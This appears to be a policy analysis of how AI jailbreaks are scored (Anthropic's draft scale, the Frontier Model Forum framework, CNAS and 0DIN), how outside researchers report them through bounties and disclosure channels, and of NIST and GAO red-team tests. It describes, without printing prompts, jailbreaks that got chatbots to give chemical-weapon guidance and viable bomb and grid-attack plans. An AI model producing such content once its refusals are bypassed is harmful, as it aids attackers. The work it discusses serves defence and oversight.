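The first row accounts for the whole disagreement. Anthropic and the government could have agreed about the prompts, the number of flaws and the manual work, and still have given severity scores several levels apart.

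Scoring capability gain is difficult partly because an assessor has to decide whether to score a jailbreak's outputs or the technique that produced them. An assessor who scores only the outputs in Amazon's report can rely on Anthropic's comparison and enter 0, but scoring the technique requires finding out what else it can unlock. Anthropic's draft leans towards scoring the technique, since its criterion is how far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker, but its rule for stopping early doesn't require anyone to try harder problems first. CyberScoop reported that officials also expected more dangerous jailbreaks to follow, but an assessor cannot score jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

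It is also unclear whether anyone can raise a finding's rating from CJS-0 once scoring has stopped. If not, the person who enters the first number can use it to end the assessment.

Assessors would also have disagreed about discoverability. In early June, Amazon was a trusted reporter and had reported the technique confidentially, which calls for a 0. But Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* repeats a report that the prompt was "fix this code", and Amazon's team had found it within days of the launch. An assessor could reasonably say the technique was so easy to find that it might as well have been public, which calls for the full score. The draft has no rule for a technique that fits both descriptions. The full score was clearly right once Katie Moussouris had outlined the technique on her company's website.

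### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum's members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Kumari's *Explained*. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

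The forum keeps four axes, now called capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, and scores each from 0 to 3. It groups the first two as severity and the last two as likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. This should keep a trivial jailbreak from getting a high rating merely because it is famous and easy to use, as it could if the scores were simply added.

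The forum also describes the top score on the capability gain axis differently. A 3 means the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as a version with no safeguards. For Fable 5, an assessor could check this by comparing the jailbroken model with Mythos 5.

A score of 0 means the attacker gains nothing over existing tools. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak scores 0 unless it produces a better attack than they offer. The forum stresses that a flaw with a score of 0 can still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

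A jailbreak scores 0 for scope if it works for only one specific action or target. It scores 3 if it works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Amazon's finding would probably score between 0 and 3.

### The CNAS axes

On June 26, before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed that the government assess jailbreaks on four axes that overlap with Anthropic's but are not identical to them.

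| CNAS axis | Range | Nearest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | From one prompt, to many in a domain, to many across several domains | Breadth |
| Depth | From a single exchange, to a longer conversation, to extended autonomous work | None |
| Unlocks | From minor or already available abilities to severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | From a single sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can copy | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

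The most important difference is depth, which CNAS scores on its own axis. UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to agentic work within days. An assessor using CJS would have to count that progress under capability gain or ease of weaponization, and two assessors might choose differently. The gap between answering a question about an attack and carrying out the attack is likely to matter more as models work for longer without supervision.

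CNAS also covers every kind of dangerous knowledge. A jailbreak that got a model to help with both hacking and biological weapons would get the top score on its universality axis, while an assessor using CJS would count only the hacking.

CNAS gives no numbers, weights or rule for combining the axes, so two agencies could agree on all four axes and still disagree about whether a jailbreak was serious overall. CNAS also doesn't separate the skill needed to use a jailbreak from the number of people who have the jailbreak. A published prompt that takes an expert a week to adapt would look much the same on the diffusion axis as one that works on the first try.

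### The comparison with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Vendors, security teams and regulators have used CVSS for nearly two decades to tell one another how bad a flaw is.

Unlike the basic CVSS score, which describes the flaw itself, a CJS level can fall when attackers acquire other tools, so it can be out of date within months. Anyone who receives a CJS level needs to know when the assessor set it and which models the assessor used for comparison.

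CVSS has also worked poorly for deciding which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing by CVSS severity alone was equivalent to choosing at random. CVSS users often ignored whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and whether attackers could reach the affected system. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Security teams also use EPSS, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

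Neither Anthropic's axes nor CNAS's include evidence that anyone has used a jailbreak. A developer could often find some by searching its usage records for similar prompts. The fewer attempts by other people it found, the more reasonable it would be to wait a few days before acting.

Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that the scale ignores what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak prompt is much more serious when used on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot. Kumari reports that Microsoft also wants people to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, instead of by the technique alone. This objection matters more for a company deciding whether to switch off one product than for a government deciding about a general-purpose model, which people use in many kinds of systems at once. But Resilient Cyber doubts that most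 companies will do the extra assessment, because few did it with CVSS.

### Who assigns the score

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer scoring a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in giving it a low score. Resilient Cyber similarly points out that the companies that sell the models are writing the scale.

The rule against lowering a level gives some protection because it stops a developer from negotiating a bad result down afterwards. But it doesn't protect the first assessment, which ends if the capability gain is scored 0. A developer can also affect the baseline by releasing new models. Five of the eight models Anthropic used to reproduce the exploit demonstration were its own.

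Outsiders can at least repeat the baseline comparison if they have the task. A developer that falsely claimed GPT-5.5 could do something would risk being caught by anyone with an account. The person who reported the jailbreak could also score it, and comparing the two scores would show on which axis they and the developer differ. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA do the assessment. That is better for serious cases, but it works only if the agencies publish enough for others to see how they reached the score. A government score of "CJS-3" with no supporting evidence would leave a developer in roughly the position Anthropic was in on June 12.

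### The moving baseline

Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with a jailbroken model than with freely available tools. When freely available models can do the same things, the score drops to 0, even though the attacker with the jailbreak can do as much as before and many other people can now do it too. The scores could therefore fall while the world becomes more dangerous.

This can happen quickly. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, built complete working exploits for Google Chrome in 50 of 410 runs, while Mythos did so in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A difference that small could be due to chance. On an internal test of taking full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. CAISI had reached a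 similar conclusion about GLM-5.3 in September. A jailbreak that exposed Mythos's ability to write browser exploits would have scored high on capability gain when Fable 5 launched in June, but by the autumn it might have scored very low.

The best reply is that a low score correctly measures something narrow, which is how much restricting a particular model would prevent. If attackers can download a model that writes exploits almost as well as Mythos, switching off Fable 5 takes a tool from defenders and hardly hinders attackers. A government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know this. It also needs to know how dangerous AI-assisted hacking has become overall, but a jailbreak score is the wrong way to measure that. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA meet developers every month to follow the balance between attackers and defenders, which would be one way to track the overall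 danger.

This reply is less convincing when the baseline includes other models with poor safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, the forum's framework counts models with fewer safeguards among the attacker's alternatives. One careless developer can then lower the scores of jailbreaks for everyone else's models, and each company can point to another when someone reports a flaw. FAR.AI warned in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks four models' safeguards, that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An assessor could reduce the problem by reporting two scores, one measured against tools that anyone can use openly and another that also counts models whose safeguards an attacker would have to break.

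The industry knew about the difficulty before either scale existed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) added that a capability that is advanced today might later become common defensive practice.

### Confidential reports

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak's discoverability score drops to 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. This makes some sense, because a technique that attackers don't know is less urgent than one posted on a public forum. It also rewards researchers for reporting privately, since the developer has less reason for alarm.

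But an assessor can learn little from a technique's secrecy about how soon someone else will find it. If Amazon's researchers needed only a few days and a plain request, other people could have done the same that week. A developer could also lower the score of its own flaw without fixing anything by asking the reporter to stay silent, and officials would have the same effect if they classified the report.

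The forum's version seems better here. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a 0 for ease of discovery means an attacker would need a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure. Those obstacles remain whether or not the reporter discloses the jailbreak. FAR.AI measures something similar when it estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. An estimate in dollars or working hours is also easier to dispute than a judgement about whether a technique is obscure.

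### From a score to a response

Even if everyone accepted a score, it would not determine what a government should do. The axes leave out how many people use the model, what work defenders would lose if it were shut down, and what legal powers the government has. Anthropic lists the lack of a quick fix only as a reason to raise the severity level. If both sides had agreed in June that Amazon's finding was CJS-2, they could still have disagreed about whether to allow a week for repairs or withdraw the model that night.

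CNAS comes closest to connecting the two. It wants the government to match its response to the assessed risk. The measures it names are patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more deeply, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their systems. CNAS does not assign these measures to particular scores, which may be sensible given how little experience anyone has with them.

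A common scale would still have changed the argument in June. Officials would have had to say which abilities the jailbreak exposed and which other tools lacked them, and Anthropic would have had to show that the technique failed on harder problems. The two sides might still have disagreed, but they would have known which experiment to run.

### Adoption and criticism

Anthropic uses the scale to assess reports to its bug bounty programme on HackerOne, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on El lado del mal by the Spanish security specialist Chema Alonso. Alonso welcomes the scale, noting that many research papers measure a jailbreak only by how many prompts from a standard list it gets past a model, which gives little idea of the harm it could do. Anthropic later said it had no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak"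 of Fable 5.1. The phrase may refer to CJS-4, the scale's Critical level.

No government appears to have adopted either scale. The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments on its version until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then. Kumari reports that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

Techzine objects that Anthropic is trying to write the rules for the whole industry, though it agrees with the company that Amazon's finding was minor at most. Resilient Cyber considers Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but would prefer a body with wider membership to maintain the standard. It favours the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security organisation OWASP that covers many kinds of AI flaw and has reached version 0.8. The article's writer is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the suggestion.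 Representatives of NIST, the NSA, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, and this mix of agencies and companies partly answers the complaint that labs control the standard used to judge them.

Resilient Cyber's greatest worry is that every company and regulator will invent a separate scale. There is already a rival that works on quite different principles. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a score from 0 to 10:

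Score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

Here *V* is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects an attacker can adapt it to, and *F* the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95. The formula doesn't compare the output with information that is already freely available, so a jailbreak that drew the same public tutorial out of every company's models could score highly with 0DIN but be rated CJS-0 by Anthropic.

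## How outside researchers report jailbreaks

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to report it to somebody who can fix it before anyone can score it. Amazon could take its finding about Fable 5 directly to Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive could raise it with the treasury secretary. Independent researchers rarely have such contacts, so they depend on the reporting channels that developers offer. The terms of those channels largely determine whether other developers, the government and the public learn of a finding.

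### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software companies and security researchers argued for years over how to handle flaws before settling on coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the program, then keeps it secret for a limited time, called an embargo, while the company writes a patch. The finder may publish once the patch is out or the embargo ends. This keeps attackers from learning about the flaw from the finder during the embargo, and the deadline pushes the company to fix it.

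Under the older norms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, an embargo lasted a few months, and the finder could still tell other affected companies privately. Anthropic allows less time when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, although a patch or a compelling security reason can change the date.

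One flaw may affect many companies, because their products often share code. Someone then has to identify those companies and get them to agree on a disclosure date. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. It takes the report, contacts the affected companies, helps arrange the fixes and the embargo, and then publishes an advisory. Its staff use an online platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). The centre's guide to the process is 121 pages long, according to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, and includes advice on what to do when something goes wrong.

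A software flaw handled this way becomes known first to the finder, then to the affected companies and finally to the public, so no single company can keep it secret indefinitely.

### Finding somewhere to send a jailbreak

Reporting a jailbreak can fail at the first step, when the researcher contacts the developer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS Research, tried to report a universal jailbreak to xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI. The company's bounty programme excludes problems with the model itself and directs reports of them to an email address. Barton-Cooper emailed screenshots to that address, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

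The company may have fixed the weakness without saying so. Retrying the prompt would have given Barton-Cooper some idea of whether it had, but not whether a fix was on the way or when it would be safe to publish. For coordinated disclosure to work, the company has to share that information with the researcher.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind and Meta also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google launched a bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* confirms that it excludes jailbreaks, though Google encourages researchers to report them by other means, preferably the feedback button inside its products. Besides claiming that repairs take long-term work, Google gives a practical reason in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The button records details that the company's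 safety teams need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version and the user's context.

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that a useful report gives the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, but most forms collect only the model's name.

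A feedback button is still a poor way to report a universal jailbreak. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's, they could mark an answer as unsafe but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it. They got no acknowledgement and could not track the report. A separate form for unlawful content carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Google could address its own objection with a form that records the technical details automatically and has space to describe the method.

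In its older terms on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI explained that safety problems are not discrete bugs that developers can fix directly, a reason much like Google's claim about repairs, and sent reports of them to a separate form. In March 2026, it launched a public bounty for safety problems such as hijacked AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have a discrete remedy. Outside researchers can usually demonstrate the harm, but only the developer is likely to know whether such a remedy exists.

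Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary bug bounty too. But it invites people to email it jailbreaks in both the bounty's terms, dated May 2026, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), though the two documents give different addresses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate slightly when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere to send a jailbreak for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

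The legal position of people who use those addresses is less clear. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow its policy in good faith. But the policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's systems and excludes adversarial testing of its models. A researcher who emails a jailbreak can't be sure that either promise applies, and may have broken the company's usage rules while finding the jailbreak.

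### Liability as a reason for silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may have a legal motive for leaving reports unanswered. If a jailbroken model helps someone cause harm, the victims might sue the developer for negligence, and their case would be stronger if they could show that the developer knew of the danger. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this could deter developers from documenting risks at all.

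The evidence that concern about liability affects how labs treat jailbreak reports is indirect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI later backed away from the bill, which Anthropic had opposed from the start. This shows that labs care about liability, but nobody has shown that a lab ignored a report because of it. Reports could also go unanswered because a lab's safety team is overworked.

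Ignoring a report to avoid creating a record is also risky. The researcher keeps a copy of the email, and an automated reply suggests that it arrived, so a court might conclude that the company was warned and did nothing. Fear of liability gives a company less reason to ignore jailbreak reports than to have no inbox for them or to avoid writing down how serious it thinks they are. Either of the last two would leave the company knowing less about its own product.

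The same fear can discourage companies from telling one another or the government about flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect it to bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The forum wants voluntary sharing kept separate from legal duties to report, so that discussing a weakness does not trigger such a duty. Its members would bear those duties, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible that a lab would say less in a meeting if every remark could start a regulatory process.

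### The terms of the bounty programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks that draw out dangerous biological information. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which began in April, both require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In July OpenAI (2026) made its programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward. The same month Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave set out its terms, which are very different.

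| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Anyone, without an NDA |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Publishing the finding | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | The NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic have agreed on timing |
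| Telling other developers | Only with Anthropic's consent | Covered by the NDA | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the biology programmes' NDAs bind researchers indefinitely, whereas an embargo ends. Barton-Cooper had signed nothing with xAI, so could write about the unanswered report ten months later. A researcher who submitted a similar finding to one of the biology programmes would need permission to write about it. Anthropic, however, reserves the right to use, share and publish what participants submit.

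Some secrecy is reasonable given what participants receive. Anthropic gives them a free copy of its latest model with the live classifiers, permission to attack it, and the set of harmful biological questions that a jailbreak has to answer. An attacker could learn what to look for from the questions alone. Participants may also test classifiers that Anthropic has not yet launched. Secrecy also makes sense because a harmful biological answer stays dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced it, whereas a software exploit becomes much less useful once users have patched the software.

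None of this justifies keeping a jailbreak's existence secret forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This seems a reasonable compromise, since an attacker would gain little from learning that someone broke a model's biological safeguards in May and the company repaired them in June. The biology programmes could adopt such an NDA without releasing their questions or classifier designs.

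Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than biological ones because of external pressure. The timing supports their explanation, because the company opened its cyber programme only after the government had restricted Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. But the lasting danger of biological information is also a reason for stricter terms on biological jailbreaks, and both explanations could be true.

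### Who judges the report

The companies that run these programmes also decide how much to pay for each finding. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the model's answers were. OpenAI publishes a more definite test, which requires one prompt to get answers to five biological safety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. But it awards smaller sums for partial success at its own discretion, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participants in both programmes never see the grading rubric.

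Secrecy makes unfair severity ratings harder to correct. If a company rates a finding as minor, a researcher bound by an NDA can't show it to an independent biologist for a second opinion. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several labs before release and has personal contacts at others, but it has met similar difficulties. Labs listen to its findings but dispute their severity, and they alone decide when to update their safeguards.

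Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for a rubric precise enough that an expert could tell whether a finding qualifies. Anthropic's draft severity scale partly meets this request, but only for cyber jailbreaks. A detailed biological rubric might help an attacker by showing which details matter most, so a company has some reason not to publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often this happens. An expert working under the same NDA could hear appeals without making the rubric public.

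Some researchers stay away from bounty programmes because of their terms. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the NDA and to the lack of recourse after a rejection. One wrote that the work matched their interests but that the NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured how many skilled people opt out. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels, someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market. Its own open cyber programme requires no NDA but pays nothing, which is also a deterrent.

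### Other developers with the same weakness

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a proposal for handling such flaws that the two wrote with 32 others. Researchers would fill in a standard report that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it appears. Developers would pay for reports of a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every affected company and to government agencies, and would decide how long to wait before making sensitive ones public. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, had already proposed adapting the procedure for reporting software flaws to AI, where they found that reporting was largely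 ad hoc.

The centre does not yet exist, but in March 2025 the labs in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's six listed members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to test their own models or improve their defences. The legal terms are meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

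According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but they studied public reporting systems and might not have seen confidential exchanges. The forum says its members' sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples or figures, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask it to publish how much members use the channel.

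An outside researcher can't submit a finding to this exchange or find out whether a finding was shared there. If the researcher tells Anthropic, Anthropic may tell the other five members. SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs are not members, although the forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. A conscientious researcher may therefore have to contact each developer separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

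Their tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to reduce this to one form. Researchers first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not accept such material and directs it to the proper authorities. Only six fields are compulsory, and up to 30 are available for more detail. FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems affected. The researcher chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it personally.

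Researchers can report jailbreaks to the CERT Coordination Center. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports arrive in VINCE, where the centre's staff and an AI security team at the university review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that everyone can use to refer to it. These numbers may not suit jailbreaks well, because a CVE entry normally identifies affected versions of a product, and users see no new version number when a lab changes a classifier.

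When it launched in July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its design, but that does not commit them to act on the reports it sends. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. To reduce this risk, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. Each recipient still gets a copy, so a report sent to 12 organisations can leak from any of them. For a dangerous jailbreak, a researcher might do better to choose the CERT Coordination Center as the only recipient and let its staff decide who else needs the details.

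### Telling the government

None of these channels is guaranteed to include governments. FLARE-AI can address a report to public agencies, but its designers do not present it as a way to meet legal reporting duties. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the forum, so Amazon had a private channel for its finding that June, but the channel did not include government officials.

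The biology bounties may prevent researchers from telling officials about jailbreaks. Anthropic's published terms forbid disclosure outside the programme without its consent and list no exception for public bodies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want future NDAs to let researchers notify governments and other affected labs. Without such an exception, a researcher who thinks a company is ignoring a serious flaw has to ask that company for permission to warn the authorities. Once warned, officials could test other developers' models for the same weakness and judge its severity for themselves.

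Anthropic has accepted a similar exception in Project Glasswing. It says participating organisations may share their findings with regulators and government agencies if they follow responsible-disclosure norms. Those findings mostly concern flaws in ordinary software, so sharing them risks less embarrassment for the company, but the arrangement shows that confidentiality rules can still allow governments access.

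The shutdown of Fable 5 is the best argument against a broad exception, because a lab that expects the same treatment will be less willing to invite outsiders to attack its models. Government agencies can also leak, and an agency that hacks foreign targets may want to use a working technique itself.

An exception that let researchers report only to a technical government body such as CAISI would carry less risk than one that let them report to any official. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify affected labs and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. Simultaneous notice would stop a company from suppressing a report, but the company would have no time to reproduce the result before officials asked about it. Giving the company a head start of a few days would help with most findings, but would be hard to defend for a jailbreak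 that criminals were already using.

### What the public learns

The public usually hears of a jailbreak when a lab chooses to mention it or when the finder posts it on social media. Posting it can be dangerous if the weakness still exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse help finders publish with credit once the embargo ends and pay them from a fund supported by the labs. It would also release figures for each model on the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

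Such figures would be of little use to attackers and would let customers and officials compare companies. But a simple count of reports would make more open labs look less secure, because a lab that pays well and accepts reports from anyone will receive more of them than one with no reporting channel. To put the counts in context, the clearinghouse could publish how many people had tried to break each model, and for how long, alongside the number who succeeded.

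## Two government tests whose details were withheld

The US government has also withheld evidence of AI security failures from companies and the public. In October 2024, NIST ran a red-teaming exercise whose report was never published. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, secretly tested four chatbots. It published its conclusions that November but withheld the prompts and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which result.

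### The exercise in Arlington

About 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST organised the event through ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, with Humane Intelligence, which specialises in testing AI systems. The researchers found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. That number is hard to interpret without the report, because getting a model to state a falsehood and getting it to leak personal data might each count as one way.

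A participant wrote in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group's report documented the vulnerabilities and the exploits they had used, but "was never published". The participant noted that this was in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

WIRED first reported the story in August 2025. Anonymous sources told the magazine that the report was one of several NIST documents on AI that stayed unpublished for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. One participant thought officials were moving away from topics related to diversity. Others suspected that the government had become more interested in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, or wanted a closer relationship with technology companies.

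These explanations are compatible, and the timing fits all of them. The report may also have stalled because it was finished in the last weeks of an administration, when the people who would approve it were leaving. None of WIRED's sources suggested that the findings were too dangerous to release.

The report still appears to be unpublished. NIST (2025) did publish a report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation that combined model testing, red teaming and field testing. Its conclusion presents the pilot as an advance in measuring AI systems, so it is a poor substitute for an account of 139 attacks. But it was published ten months into Trump's second term, so the administration had probably not banned all publication of ARIA's red-teaming work.

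According to WIRED, the companies whose systems the researchers attacked, including Meta, sent representatives to the exercise. Those companies could learn from it without a report, so the lack of one mainly hurt other developers and anyone who wanted to run a similar test. The Decoder notes that new federal guidelines were calling for this kind of testing at the time.

### How GAO tested the chatbots

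Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested GAO's audit because she wanted to know how people could use commercial AI tools for malicious purposes. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users without the developers' knowledge. CAISI tests models with the labs' help, so GAO's approach gives a better idea of what a customer with no inside knowledge can obtain.

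The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms in the United States. They wrote two scenarios, one about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, tested each platform once and labelled the results A to D. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

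All four platforms refused some requests, but the investigators got past the refusals and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, according to MeriTalk (2026).

GAO then checked the information through research, site visits and conversations with experts, and called the resulting plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, a lower bar than whether the attack would succeed. GAO also changed some checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction.

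It also found mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. However, Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that the two platforms tested on explosives were "free of hallucinations" (Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026)). The wrong date appears to contradict this, since only the explosives plans seem to have included exact dates. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions, which an expert had confirmed would work.

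One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

### What GAO withheld

GAO's report lists general types of bypass technique but withholds the prompts, the names of the platforms behind each result and some details of the plans. GAO withheld this information because it could help others repeat the experiments. Walsh told Cybernews that there was "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research, but that staying quiet would have meant ignoring the problem.

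The case for withholding working prompts and bomb-making instructions is as strong here as for other jailbreaks, but there is less reason to withhold the platforms' names. Since all four platforms failed, an attacker would learn little from knowing which one failed at which task, though the names might save some time. But publishing them would have encouraged readers to rank the companies, and the test could not support a ranking, because a platform that failed on the grid scenario might have refused to help with explosives, or the reverse.

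A fairer comparison requires naming the systems tested, as one private test did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as would-be attackers, questioned ten chatbots and published the results for each. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of them and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%.

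Claude could do well in the campaign group's test and still fail GAO's, because the group counted how often a chatbot helped across many responses, while GAO's investigators kept trying until they had what they needed. The first kind of result is more useful to a parent or a school, and the second to someone worried about a determined attacker.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, all sent written responses. GAO accepted some of their objections and rejected others.

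| Objection | Raised by | GAO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tests captured one moment, had too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons among platforms | Anthropic | Agreed |
| GAO did not compare the chatbots with ordinary internet searches | Anthropic | Agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but considered measuring any speed advantage outside its scope |
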